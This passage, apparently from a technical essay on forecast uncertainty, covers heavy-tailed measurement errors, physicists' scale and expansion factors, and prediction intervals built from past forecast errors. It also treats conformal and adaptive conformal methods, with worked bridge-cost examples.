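| Stable particles | 3.5 | 0.7% | 0.05% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Medicine | 3.3 | 2.0% | 0.3% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| All particle physics | 2.8 | 2.4% | 0.4% | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Nuclear physics | 2.0 | 3.3% | 0.9% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| National measurement standards | 1.9 | 6.2% | 1.6% | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Fundamental constants | 1.8 | 7.8% | 2.9% | 7.2 | 3.7 |
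| All interlaboratory tests | 1.6 | 12% | 4.2% | 9.0 | 4.6 |

The stable particles are a subset of the particle data, and the national standards are a subset of the interlaboratory tests. The constants are an extra set of seven quantities. Bailey included them to see whether physicists measure important quantities more reliably, and apparently they don't.

He also estimated the curves for single measurements, which are the ones needed to correct a single estimate. These have slightly heavier tails than the curves for differences, with ν between about 1.5 and 2.9. Their scales are mostly between 0.7 and 1.0, so researchers judge the typical size of their errors fairly well, and physicists may even overstate it.

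This makes stretching the normal curve a poor repair, because the stretched curve is much too wide in the middle and still far too thin at the ends. A normal curve must be stretched by a factor of about 2 to cover 95% of the nuclear differences. It then puts 38% of differences within one stated standard error, while the real figure is 62%. It puts one in a million beyond ten stated standard errors, while the real figure is 9,000 in a million.

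The heavy tails don't come mainly from old or careless work. About 93% of the interlaboratory data, which have the heaviest tails, were less than 16 years old, and dropping everything from before 2000 hardly changed ν for most fields. Publication bias isn't a good explanation either. If errors were normal, millions of other studies would have to be suppressed for each false result of five standard errors that got published. Outside Bailey's own data, 87 psychology replications differed from the original results by more than two standard errors in 31% of cases and by more than five in 2.3%. Bailey finds this consistent with ν of about 3 plus some selection of striking results.

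Some of the largest misses were plain blunders. One laboratory measuring radioactivity in water reported 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram when the true value was about 31, a miss of about 170,000 stated standard errors. Others had subtle causes. In 1996 Germany's national measurement institute, whose scientists are among the best in the world at this kind of work, published a value for Newton's gravitational constant about 50 standard errors from the accepted one. It took eight years to trace the error to a plausible but wrong assumption about one electrical component.

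Mixing normal curves produces a Student-t tail only if their widths vary enough, and Bailey proposes a reason why they would. Suppose hidden faults come in all sizes t, with their frequency falling as 1/t^α, and a research team checks its result under N different conditions. A large fault will usually make the checks disagree, and the team will find it. The fault survives if the checks happen to agree, which becomes less likely as the fault or the number of checks grows. The errors from surviving faults then very closely follow a Student-t curve with ν = N − 1 + α. With α = 1, a ν of 2 or 3 would mean the team had effectively made only two or three independent checks. That seems believable, since checks made by the same people on the same apparatus are never fully independent. But Bailey infers the number of checks from ν and has no separate count to compare it with.

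### Where the tails are light

A few of Bailey's subsets come much closer to the normal curve. The lightest tail is in comparisons of physical standards, such as mass and length, among the national laboratories of Germany, Japan, the United States, Britain, Canada and France, where Bailey got ν = 9.9 ± 2.6. At ν = 10, about one difference in 2,000 exceeds five standard errors, which is still roughly a thousand times the normal rate.

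The laboratories' excellence does not fully explain this, because when the same six laboratories measured chemicals in samples, such as mercury in salmon or chromium in steel, ν was 2.1. Skill at estimating errors in one kind of work apparently did not carry over to the other, which is a reason not to exempt a group of experts from correction because of its reputation.

Light tails can also mean that everybody is making the same mistake. The six laboratories share methods and compare results regularly, and each comparison takes place over a fairly short time. Bailey points out that measurements with shared biases tend to agree even when they are wrong. For example, Millikan and his current or former students published results for the electron's charge from the oil-drop method that agreed closely for a decade, and the error was found only after other groups tried a method based on X-rays.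 The stable-particle results published since 2000 have a ν of 7.6, but more than a third of them came from two very similar experiments, so it isn't clear whether physicists got better at stating their errors or just became less independent. The results from those two experiments had a ν of 6.7 and the rest had a ν of 5.3, which isn't a significant difference. Bailey therefore regards the observed tails as a lower bound on the real ones.

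### Exponential rules beyond the data

Bailey lists several earlier studies that found exponential tails and notes that all of them left out some measurements. Shlyakhter's, for example, cut off its data at ten standard errors. The largest, published by M. Jeng in 2007, applied nearly the same pairwise method as Bailey's to 315 particle properties, but first discarded the 20% of the data that disagreed most. Even after these exclusions, all the studies had more errors beyond about five standard errors than an exponential curve predicts.

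Lévy curves also fit badly, 4 to 30 times worse than Student-t curves by chi-squared, the usual measure of misfit. One likely reason is that the medical and particle tails fall faster than x^(−2), which no Lévy curve except the normal can do. That can't be the whole explanation, because the interlaboratory tail is heavy enough for a Lévy curve.

Shlyakhter's factor for 95% ranges agrees well with Bailey's data. His curve with u = 1 leaves 5% of errors beyond 3.9 standard errors, and Bailey's figures are 3.7 for particle physics and 4.0 for nuclear physics. Further out, the curve predicts too few errors. Integrating the compound formula at u = 1 gives 1.8% beyond five standard errors and 0.02% beyond ten. The particle data have 2.4% and 0.4%, and the nuclear data 3.3% and 0.9%, so at ten standard errors the exponential rule is too low by a factor of about 20 to 40. The two measures differ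 slightly, since Shlyakhter compared old values with much better new ones, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. A 99% range for a nuclear measurement would need to be about 3.7 times as wide as a normal curve implies, while u = 1 gives a factor of 2.2.

Bailey accepts that the power law could be an artifact of lumping together many kinds of quantity, each with exponential errors, though the quality of the error estimates would have to vary wildly from one quantity to another. Even if this is true, the lumped curve is still the right one for someone who doesn't know which kind of quantity she is estimating.

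The chance that the engineer's bridge will cost more than 180 million dollars depends heavily on the choice of curve. It was 0.04% on the stretched normal curve and 0.23% on the compound curve. On a Student-t curve with ν = 2 and the same 90% range as the stretched curve, it is 1.3%, more than 30 times the chance on the stretched curve.

The evidence for a power law doesn't justify extending it indefinitely. For Oerlemans' sea-level projection, a Student-t curve with ν = 2 and a scale of one standard error (26 cm) gives a 2.3% chance of a rise of more than 150 cm, close to the compound curve's 1.8%. For a rise of more than three metres, the Student-t curve gives about 0.5% and the compound curve about 0.01%. Glaciologists' knowledge of how fast ice can melt is surely a better guide to a rise that large than a curve fitted to particle physics and medical trials. Shlyakhter raised the same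 problem with his own, thinner tails, and suggested cutting them off where outside knowledge rules out the extremes, but he admitted that such knowledge is often too vague to determine where to cut.

### Two corrections that physicists use

When measurements scatter more than their stated errors allow, the excess is sometimes called dark uncertainty, a term from the chemists Thompson and Ellison. Its source is unknown, but the scatter shows that the stated errors leave something out. Bailey reports that in 6 of 28 comparisons between national laboratories, the results scattered more than five times as widely as they should have.

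Physicists who compile reference values have to deal with this routinely. The best-known compilers are an international collaboration that publishes the Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024). They average the available measurements of each quantity, giving more weight to those with smaller errors, and then calculate a scale factor:

S = √(χ²/(N − 1)), where χ² is the sum of ((measurement − average)/stated error)²

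If the stated errors of N measurements are right, χ² should be about N − 1 and S about 1. When S is larger than 1, the compilers usually multiply the error of the average by S.

The mass of the neutral kaon, a short-lived particle, is a good example. An edition of the listings excerpted by ORKG Ask, a search service for scientific papers, gives four measurements in MeV, each with its errors combined: 497.583 ± 0.021, 497.625 ± 0.031, 497.661 ± 0.033 and 497.742 ± 0.085. Their weighted average is 497.614 ± 0.015. The squared deviations add up to 6.7, where we would expect about 3, so S = √(6.7/3), or 1.5, and the published error is 0.022. But four measurements are too few to tell much about the scatter. If all the stated errors were correct, an S of 1.5 or more would still occur by chance about 8% of the time.

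Hanson looked at 64 of the group's tables with three or more measurements. Half of them had a scale factor, which averaged 2.0, even though the compilers had already left out results they considered unreliable.

CODATA, the committee that recommends values for the fundamental constants, calls its correction an expansion factor. It multiplies the stated errors of a set of conflicting measurements by a common factor, chosen so that no measurement lies more than about two of its enlarged errors from the fitted value:

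expansion factor ≈ largest value of |measurement − fitted value| / (2 × stated error)

*CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024) multiplies the stated errors of 16 measurements of Newton's gravitational constant by 3.9, which means that the worst measurement was nearly eight of its own stated errors from the recommended value. The factor and the recommended value, 6.67430 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units, are unchanged from the 2018 edition. Even after the correction, the stated uncertainty of the constant is only about 22 parts in a million. *Space-Based Lock-In Determination of Newton's Gravitational Constant* (2026) cites smaller factors of 2.5 for the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, and 1.7 for frequencies measured in simple atoms.

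A new measurement has since cast some doubt on that figure. Physicists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology spent ten years repeating a French experiment from 2007. To guard against bias, a colleague of the lead physicist altered some of the data by a number kept secret until the analysis was done. According to SciTechDaily's *The Most Elusive Number in Physics Just Got Even More Mysterious*, the published result is 6.67387 × 10⁻¹¹. That is 0.0235% below the French value and 2.9 standard errors below the recommended value, even using the recommended value's enlarged standard error. The new measurement has an error of its own, so the real conflict is smaller than 2.9 suggests, but the factor of 3.9 doesn't look excessive.

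Both corrections widen the error distribution but keep its normal shape. The Particle Data Group says it treats each error "as if it were Gaussian". This is reasonable for a table of reference values, since most readers want a central value and a rough idea of how far to trust it. Student-t curves are an alternative that would also reduce the influence of outliers on the average, and *Alternative to the application of PDG scale factors* (Erler and Ferro-Hernandez, 2020) proposes another. Hanson compared normal and Student-t curves in simulations with 20 measurements each. Using a Student-t curve with ν = 3 made the estimates only about 4% less accurate when the errors were normal, but using a normal curve did badly when they were heavy-tailed.

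Neither factor can help with a quantity that someone has estimated only once, because N − 1 is zero and there is no scatter to work from. A forecast of an event that has never happened has the same problem, and even a dozen forecasts may agree only because the forecasters share assumptions, as Millikan's students did. Any correction has to come from the errors people made in estimating other things.

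## Ranges built directly from past forecast errors

Most of the corrections described so far start with the width of a stated range. A simpler method collects the errors of past forecasts of the same kind and places their distribution around the new central forecast. The forecaster's overconfidence doesn't affect the result, because the calculation uses only her central forecasts and the outcomes.

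W. H. Williams and M. L. Goodman published the method in 1971 to put limits around economic forecasts. Statisticians call the result an empirical prediction interval. The analyst first sorts past errors by horizon, meaning how far ahead each forecast was made, because distant forecasts usually miss by more. The range for a new five-year forecast then comes from the errors of old five-year forecasts. If a tenth of those forecasts were too low by 12% or more, the new one has a 10% chance of being too low by at least that much. Meteorologists draw the "cone of uncertainty" on hurricane maps this way.

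### From ten old errors to an 80% range

Suppose the engineer has forecast the cost of ten earlier bridges. The invented errors below show how far each actual cost was above or below her forecast, as a percentage of the forecast:

−24, −12, −7, −2, +3, +9, +16, +25, +37, +55

Her new forecast is 100 million dollars, and its 80% range is roughly the whole span of the record, 76 to 155 million. Ten errors divide the number line into eleven gaps, counting the two open ends, and if the new bridge is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to land in any of them. Nine of the gaps lie between the smallest and largest errors, so the whole span has an 82% chance of containing the cost. Dropping the smallest and largest errors keeps eight of the ten, but the resulting range of 88 to 137 million is too narrow. Only seven of the eleven gaps lie between −12 and +37, so that range has a 64% chance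 of containing the cost.

She could also fit a normal curve centred on her forecast. The root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) is 24.8%, and the central 80% of a normal curve extends 1.28 standard deviations each way, so her 80% range would be 68 to 132 million. The quantile-ratio rule gives a similar range. If she had given plus or minus 20% as a 90% range for every old forecast, six of the ten costs would have fallen inside, and the rule would turn her new range into an 80% range of 70 to 130 million.

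The first range is much higher than the other two because the bridges usually cost more than she forecast, with a median error of +6%. Using the old errors unchanged applies this bias to the new bridge, while centring a normal curve on the forecast removes it. As a compromise, she could subtract 6 percentage points from every error, which removes the bias but keeps the lopsided shape and gives a range of 70 to 149 million. Which range is best depends on whether the bias will last, and ten errors are too few to tell.

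### A test on US energy projections

Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tried all three versions on the *Annual Energy Outlook*, the series that also supplied Shlyakhter's energy data. They used the 1982 to 2016 editions and 18 quantities, such as the price of oil, coal production and total electricity sales. They added a fourth method that needs no old forecasts. For a forecast five years ahead, for example, it uses the standard deviation of the changes in the quantity itself over every past five-year period.

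For prices, they measured errors on a logarithmic scale, which matters because the percentage errors were sometimes enormous. A natural gas price forecast that is five times too high has an error of 400%, but on the log scale the error is 1.6, which is only about two standard deviations for a forecast ten years out.

The resulting ranges are wide for prices and fairly narrow for most other quantities. For projections five years ahead, the standard deviation of the errors was 0.61 on the log scale for the natural gas price and 4.4% for electricity sales. An 80% range for the gas price therefore runs from a bit under half the projection to a bit over twice it, while the range for electricity sales extends less than 6% to either side.

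To see which method would have worked in practice, Kaack and colleagues fitted the distributions to data from 1985 to 2002 and scored them on the editions of 2003 to 2014. (They left out 2009, when the agency updated its main projection but not its alternative scenarios.) They used the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − H(y))² dy

Here F(y) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be y or less, and H(y) is 0 for values of y below the actual outcome and 1 for values at or above it. Lower scores are better. If the forecast is a single number with no range, the score is the size of the error.

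The score, where lower is better, penalises ranges for being too wide as well as too narrow. Suppose two forecasters both predict that the bridge will cost 100 million, one with a standard deviation of 10 million and the other with 25 million. If the bridge costs exactly 100 million, the first forecaster does better, scoring 2.3 against 5.8. If it costs 130 million, the second does better, scoring 18.7 against 24.4.

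| Method | Quantities for which it scored best |
|---|---|
| Old errors as they are (Williams and Goodman) | 2 of 18 |
| Old errors with their median subtracted | 4 of 18 |
| Normal curve with the standard deviation of old errors | 9 of 18 |
| Normal curve with the standard deviation of past changes | 3 of 18 |

The normal curve fitted to old errors ranked first or second for 14 of the 18 quantities. However, the best method beat the second best by less than 3% for 11 quantities, and for a few of those, one more year of data changed which method came first.

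The agency's own scenarios were a weak benchmark for all the methods. On average, the span from the lowest to the highest scenario contained only 14% of the actual values. That span isn't strictly a stated range, because the agency doesn't attach a probability to it and each scenario changes only one or a few assumptions. But it is the only indication of uncertainty the *Outlook* gives readers, and the normal curve did significantly better than the scenarios for every quantity.

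Williams and Goodman's original version did worst because it adjusts forecasts as if past bias will continue. Shifting the projections by their past median error made them less accurate for 16 of the 18 quantities. For example, the agency's coal price projections were too high for many years and then too low for many years, so a correction based on the first period would have lowered projections in the second that were already too low.

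### Why a normal curve did well here

Shlyakhter, Bailey and Hanson all found that a normal curve fits past errors badly. Unlike Kaack and colleagues, they divided each error by the width of its stated uncertainty range before looking at the distribution, so their results conflict with those of Kaack and colleagues less than they seem to.

Dividing errors by the stated width can create a heavy tail even when the errors themselves have none. Suppose a forecaster's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. She correctly states a standard error of 10 for half her forecasts, but states 2 for the other half. In the second half, a miss of 10 is still only one true standard deviation, but it counts as five stated standard errors. About 16% of all her normalised deviations will therefore exceed five. The energy projections probably had this problem in an extreme form, since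 the low and high projections for some sectors coincided.

Each of Kaack's distributions also contains errors from only one agency's forecasts of one quantity at one horizon, so it should be closer to normal than a mixture of errors from unrelated measurements.

Energy forecast errors may still have heavy tails. Kaack and colleagues had at most 31 errors for each quantity and horizon, and 19 at the longest horizon they analysed. A standard test did not reject a normal distribution for most of the quantities, but with so few errors it would often miss a moderately heavy tail. Kaack and colleagues warn that a normal curve may understate the chance of extreme errors. Using the past errors themselves as the distribution would be worse in this respect, because it gives no probability to an error larger than the largest in the record.

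The scoring rule also hardly distinguishes between forecasts of the far tail. If an extreme outcome occurs that one forecaster gave a chance of one in a hundred and another gave one in a million, their scores will barely differ. In the part of the tail just short of that outcome, the squared difference in the formula is about 0.98 for the first forecaster and 1 for the second. A score based on the logarithm of the probability would separate them sharply. The normal curve's good results are a reason to trust it for an 80% range of energy prices, but they are little evidence that its estimate of a one-in-a-thousand shock is right.

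### The Federal Reserve's error bands

The US central bank has published the record of past forecast errors next to its economic projections since late 2007. Reifschneider and Tulip (2017) explain how and why in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*. They considered asking the policymakers to state ranges, but expected overconfidence, which persists even among people who have been warned about it. Ranges could also come from simulating the economy with a model, but they would then depend on the model being right. Past errors have the advantage of coming from forecasts made under real conditions, without knowledge of what came next.

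The record pools errors from six sources, including the bank's policymakers and staff, the Congressional Budget Office and two surveys of private forecasters. Pooling is reasonable because the sources have been about equally accurate. For each variable and horizon, the bank calculates the root-mean-square error over the previous 20 years, then adds it to and subtracts it from the median projection. If the errors are roughly normal and unbiased, the resulting range should contain the actual outcome about 70% of the time.

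The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) gives unemployment error bands of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.9 percentage points for the current year and the next two. The table applies them to the June 2025 projections.

| Year | Median projection | Lowest to highest projection by any policymaker | 70% range from past errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% | 4.3–4.6% | 3.6–5.4% |
| 2026 | 4.5% | 4.3–4.7% | 3.1–5.9% |
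| 2027 | 4.4% | 4.0–4.7% | 2.5–6.3% |

For 2027, the policymakers' projections differ by at most 0.7 points, while the range based on past errors is 3.8 points wide. Using the spread of the projections to measure uncertainty would give a range less than a fifth as wide. This method worked better for Shlyakhter and Kammen on US energy demand, where the forecasters disagreed widely.

The bands depend heavily on which 20 years of forecast errors they cover. The bank started publishing them just before the financial crisis, when the record came from two mostly calm decades. Reifschneider and Tulip found in 2017 that the crisis had considerably increased the measured uncertainty about growth, unemployment and interest rates but had hardly changed it for inflation. The bands in use when the pandemic struck in 2020 were based on errors up to 2019, so they included the financial crisis but nothing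 like a sudden shutdown of the economy. The 2025 bands cover 2005 to 2024, which includes both the crisis and the pandemic.

A single bad year can dominate such a record. Suppose the typical error is 1 point in 19 of the 20 years and 6 points in the other. The root-mean-square error is then 1.66, so the bad year makes every new range 66% wider. Once that year leaves the window, it has no effect. On the bank's present schedule, 2008 will drop out of the record in 2029 and 2020 in 2041, whether or not crises have become less likely by then.

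A longer window would smooth out these jumps, but it would also include errors from an economy that may have worked differently, so Reifschneider and Tulip chose 20 years as a compromise. Even with 20 years of errors, the 2025 band for consumer prices is narrower for the third year (1.4 points) than for the second (1.7 points). Inflation is unlikely to get easier to predict further ahead, so the record is probably too short to measure the difference.

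When Reifschneider and Tulip wrote, the European Central Bank's solution was to exclude errors larger than two standard deviations. This makes the ranges steadier, but it drops the largest deviations, as Shlyakhter did. Even if the errors were normally distributed, removing those beyond two standard deviations would shrink the measured standard deviation by 12%, and ranges meant to contain 95% of outcomes would contain about 91.5%. If the errors had heavy tails, the loss would be larger.

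Ignoring the forecaster's own view of her uncertainty can also discard useful information, because she sometimes knows that the present is unusual. The bank therefore asks each policymaker whether uncertainty is higher than, lower than or similar to the average of the past 20 years. From October 2007 to March 2013, a large majority said it was higher for growth and unemployment. In late 2007, when financial markets were already under stress, their answers added information that the past errors did not contain. But policymakers don't say how much higher or lower the uncertainty is, and the bank doesn't adjust its published bands to reflect their answers.

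### Uplifts for transport budgets

People who set a budget care mostly about the upper end of the range. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, finds it from past errors using a method he calls reference class forecasting. The planner picks a class of similar finished projects, finds the distribution of their cost overruns, and adds enough to the new estimate to reduce the chance of an overrun to an acceptable level. For the engineer's ten bridges, nine of the eleven gaps lie below +37%, so adding 37% to her forecast gives an 82% chance that the budget will be enough.

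In 2004, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI worked out such additions, or uplifts, for the UK Department for Transport. To have an even chance of staying within budget, rail planners had to add 40% to their estimate, and for an 80% chance they had to add 57%. The figures for roads were 15% and 32%. Oxford Global Projects, another consultancy, updated the evidence behind the uplifts in 2020.

Most of the 40% uplift for rail corrects for bias, and the same kind of correction made the energy projections worse. This is probably because the biases have different causes. The energy projections were too high in some periods and too low in others, depending on how markets moved. Transport planners have a standing reason to underestimate costs, since a cheap project is easier to get approved, so their errors are likely to stay in the same direction. An uplift could also change the behaviour it corrects.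 Planners who know that somebody will add 40% may start with a lower estimate, and contractors who know that the extra money is available may spend it.

### Tuning the width on held-out years

Under a normal distribution, an 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the central estimate. Shang and Haberman (2025), in *Constructing prediction intervals for the age distribution of deaths*, instead choose the multiplier using the record of past errors. Their method falls between the quantile-ratio rule and Williams and Goodman's, because the width they multiply comes from past errors rather than from anyone's stated range.

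They forecast how deaths in Japan are distributed by age, which matters to insurers who sell annuities. They split their data, which run from 1975 to 2022, into three blocks of 16 years. They fitted a forecasting model to the first block, used it to forecast the second, and calculated the standard deviation of the errors at each age. They then looked for the number by which to multiply those standard deviations so that the ranges would have contained 80% (or 95%) of the outcomes in the second block. They applied that multiplier to forecasts for the third block, which had played no part in choosing it.

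The table shows the multipliers for one of their models.

| Years ahead | 80% range, women | 80% range, men | 95% range, women | 95% range, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 2.84 | 2.85 |
| 10 | 3.87 | 6.04 | 5.23 | 7.71 |
| 15 | 3.35 | 11.84 | 11.83 | 18.55 |

For forecasts one year ahead, the multipliers are close to the normal curve's. The huge multipliers at long horizons probably come from using the standard deviation, rather than from very heavy tails. The standard deviation measures how much errors differ from their own average, so it misses any error they share. At 15 years ahead, there were only two years of errors. If both forecasts were too low, by 9 and by 11, the standard deviation would be only 1.4, and the multiplier would have to be nearly 8 to cover the larger error. The root-mean-square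 error, which measures distance from zero, would be about 10. Shang and Haberman acknowledge that the calculation is unstable at this horizon.

On the final 16 years, the tuning worked fairly well. There were twelve sets of 95% ranges, one for each combination of two data transformations, three models and two sexes, and their average coverage ran from 85% to 99%. Shang and Haberman compared them with conformal prediction, a popular method that in its simplest form is close to Williams and Goodman's. It finds the size that 95% of past errors don't exceed and extends the new range that far in each direction. The conformal ranges contained between 64% and 98% of the outcomes, fewer than the tuned ranges in all twelve cases. Conformal prediction's mathematical guarantee of coverage requires the old and new errors to be interchangeable, which they aren't in a series that drifts over time.

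The tuned ranges had better coverage partly because they were wider, and widening any range can raise its coverage. Shang and Haberman also calculated an interval score, which is the width of the range plus a penalty when the outcome falls outside it. For a 95% range, the penalty is 40 times the distance by which the range missed. Each method scored better in six of the twelve comparisons at 95%, and conformal prediction scored better in ten of the twelve at 80%. Someone who needs ranges that contain the outcome as often as stated should still prefer the tuned ones.

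*Forecasting age distribution of deaths across countries* (Shang and Haberman, 2025) repeated the exercise for 24 countries, holding out 20 years for the final test. With the better of its two ways of choosing a model's complexity, the share of outcomes that fell inside the 80% ranges differed from 80% by an average of 7 or 8 percentage points. That average doesn't show whether the ranges were too wide or too narrow. At the longest horizon, 19 years, the gap was between 10 and 20 points, partly because the multiplier again depended on only two years of errors.

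### What the record must contain

All these methods need many old forecasts with known outcomes. With n past errors, the chance that the next error falls between the smallest and the largest is (n − 1)/(n + 1). Ten errors are enough for an 80% range, but a 95% range needs 39, a 99% range needs 199, and a 99.9% range needs 1,999. An analyst with too few errors for a given range can state it only by assuming a shape for the tail, such as that of a normal curve, and the range then depends more on that assumption than on the record.

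When forecasts cover overlapping periods, a record contains fewer independent errors than forecasts. Thirty annual editions of an energy outlook contain about thirty forecasts for five years ahead, but one unexpected oil shock will cause errors in several of them. Thirty years contain only six five-year periods that don't overlap. Kaack and colleagues found that errors at longer horizons were strongly correlated from one edition to the next, so the number of independent errors is closer to six than to thirty.

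The old forecasts also have to be comparable with the new one, and the source of the errors has to be stable. Going further back or including less similar forecasts provides more errors, but those errors are less relevant to the new forecast. An analyst who expects the source to change can give recent outcomes more weight, or adjust the range after each new outcome. Kaack and colleagues tried weighting the old errors by their likely relevance and found that it seldom helped, though they thought it might work better with more data.

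A one-off event has no record of past forecast errors and no stable source of error. An engineer designing the first bridge of its kind has to use errors from forecasts about other bridges. A forecaster estimating the risk of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI has to use errors from forecasts about much less similar events, and the systems that would cause such a catastrophe are changing from year to year.

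## Rules that widen the range after each miss

A range built from past errors works only if the new case resembles the old ones. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues have developed since the late 1990s, defines this resemblance precisely and gives a mathematical guarantee when it holds. A later variant, adaptive conformal inference, does not require it and instead adjusts the width of the range after every outcome.

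### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, start with the simplest version, split conformal prediction. The analyst divides her past cases into two halves and fits a forecasting model to the first. She then uses the model to forecast the second half and writes down the size of each error, ignoring its direction. (Errors on the first half would be too small, because a model fits the cases it has already seen better than new ones.) If she has m errors and wants a miss rate of at most α, she sorts them from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

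k = (1 − α) × (m + 1), rounded up

The new range extends that far on either side of the model's new forecast.

The engineer can skip the split because she forecast the cost of each of her ten bridges before she knew it. The sizes of her errors, in percent, were 2, 3, 7, 9, 12, 16, 24, 25, 37 and 55. For an 80% range k is 9, so the range around her new forecast of 100 million dollars is 63 to 137 million. For a 90% range k is 10, which gives 45 to 155 million. For a 95% range k is 11, and since she has no eleventh error, the range is infinitely wide.

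A finite range requires at least (1 − α)/α past errors, which is 9 for a 90% range, 99 for a 99% range and 999 for a 99.9% range. That is about half of what Williams and Goodman's method needs. This method needs fewer because it ignores the direction of the errors, but that also makes the engineer's range symmetrical, even though her bridges usually cost more than she forecast. *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (Uniejewski, 2024) applies both methods to electricity prices, using the name "historical simulation" for the one with signed errors and "conformal prediction" for the one with unsigned errors.

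The new outcome is guaranteed to have a probability of at least 1 − α of falling inside the range, no matter how bad the model is or how short the record is. The proof uses the same counting as Williams and Goodman's ranges. If the new bridge is like the old ones, its error falls outside the 90% range only if it is the largest of the eleven errors, which has a probability of 1/11. A bad model makes large errors, so its ranges are wide, but they still contain the outcome with at least the guaranteed probability.

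"Like the old ones" means exchangeable. A sequence is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability distribution, so swapping past and future cases would not change that distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card affects what can come next. Costs that rise from one decade to the next are not exchangeable, because someone who saw the errors in scrambled order could guess fairly well which came last.

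Even if the cases are exchangeable, the guarantee holds only on average over all the records the engineer might have had, and the errors in her own record may be unusually small. If her errors are independent, there is about a one in ten chance that all ten fall within the smallest 80% of the errors she is liable to make. Her "90%" ranges would then contain fewer than 80% of future costs, and she would have no way of knowing.

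### When errors run together

Forecast errors in a time series usually aren't exchangeable, since a forecaster who was too low yesterday will often be too low today. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, ask why split conformal prediction often works on such data anyway. They simulated errors that share random shocks with the errors just before them. The loss of coverage looked proportional to how many steps the shocks lasted and inversely proportional to the length of the record. They then proved a bound of this kind for a broad class of series. Roughly, only the last few cases are closely related to the next one, and they are a small share of a long record.

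This explanation weakens when the dependence fades very slowly. A series has long memory if its correlations shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*, found long memory in the errors of the day-ahead electricity demand forecasts that New York's grid operator publishes each morning. They designed their method on data from 2005 to 2013, then applied it once to the 111,010 hours from January 2014 to August 2026. For each hour of the day, they took the typical error from one block of 730 days and the width of the range from the next 730 days.

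The 90% ranges contained 89.5% of the outcomes. They were also about as narrow as they could have been, with an average width of 5.8% of the forecast, against 5.9% for fixed ranges calculated afterwards from the outcomes.

Coverage in single years ran from 83.3% in 2016 to 93.4% in 2019, so the worst year had two thirds more misses than it should have had. That is a modest failure compared with most of the records in the earlier sections, but the twelve-year average understates the misses for someone who relied on the ranges only in 2016. Zhai and colleagues' theorems also assume that the statistics of the series don't change over time, and they cover a single calculation rather than the daily recalculation used here. The good coverage is therefore more an empirical result for these forecasts than a consequence of the theory.

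### The adaptive rule

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the future resembles the past. They replace the fixed target α with a working miss rate, αₜ, which changes after each forecast:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ (gamma) is the step size. Split conformal prediction then gives the next range, using αₜ₊₁ as the miss rate. A miss lowers this rate, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it a little, which narrows it.

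Suppose the engineer's firm forecasts a series of bridges with a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05. A miss lowers the working rate by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. In the table, the second and third forecasts miss. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the firm's past errors follow a normal curve on which a 90% range has a half-width of 20 million dollars, and that the new errors don't change that curve.

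| Forecast | Working miss rate | Half-width (millions) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 20.0 | hit |
| 2 | 0.105 | 19.7 | miss |
| 3 | 0.060 | 22.9 | miss |
| 4 | 0.015 | 29.6 | hit |
| 5 | 0.020 | 28.3 | hit |
| 6 | 0.025 | 27.3 | hit |
| 7 | 0.030 | 26.4 | hit |
| 8 | 0.035 | 25.6 | hit |
| 9 | 0.040 | 25.0 | hit |
| 10 | 0.045 | 24.4 | hit |
| 11 | 0.050 | 23.8 | |

After the two misses the firm is issuing 98.5% ranges to get 90% coverage, and seven hits later it is still issuing 95% ranges. If the fourth forecast had missed as well, the working rate would have dropped to −0.030. No finite range has a negative miss rate, so the rule would have set an infinite one. An infinite range can't miss, so the rate would then have risen by 0.005 per forecast, and at least six forecasts in a row would have given no information about the cost.

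Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their tests. With that value, the same ten outcomes would leave the working rate at 0.095, and it would take 23 misses in a row to make the range infinite. A larger step adapts faster but makes the widths less stable.

### What the rule guarantees

With a 10% target, one miss moves the working rate as far as nine hits move it back. The rate can therefore stay put only if one forecast in ten misses. It can't wander off either, because below 0 the ranges are infinite and every forecast is a hit, while above 1 they are empty and every forecast is a miss. From this Gibbs and Candès get a limit on the share of misses in the first T forecasts:

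|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT)

With a starting value of 0.1, the right-hand side is 19/T for a step size of 0.05 and 181/T for 0.005. The share of misses is therefore guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the target after 1,900 forecasts with the larger step and 18,100 with the smaller one. The same argument gives a tighter limit on excess misses. The number of misses never exceeds a tenth of the forecasts by more than 3 with the larger step or 21 with the smaller one. These limits hold for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent trying to defeat the rule.

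The guarantee covers only the long-run average. A forecaster could meet it without looking at any data, by repeatedly issuing nine infinite ranges and then one empty range. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a forecaster as a baseline to show that perfect long-run coverage can be useless. The case for the adaptive rule therefore depends on how wide its ranges are and whether its misses are spread out over time.

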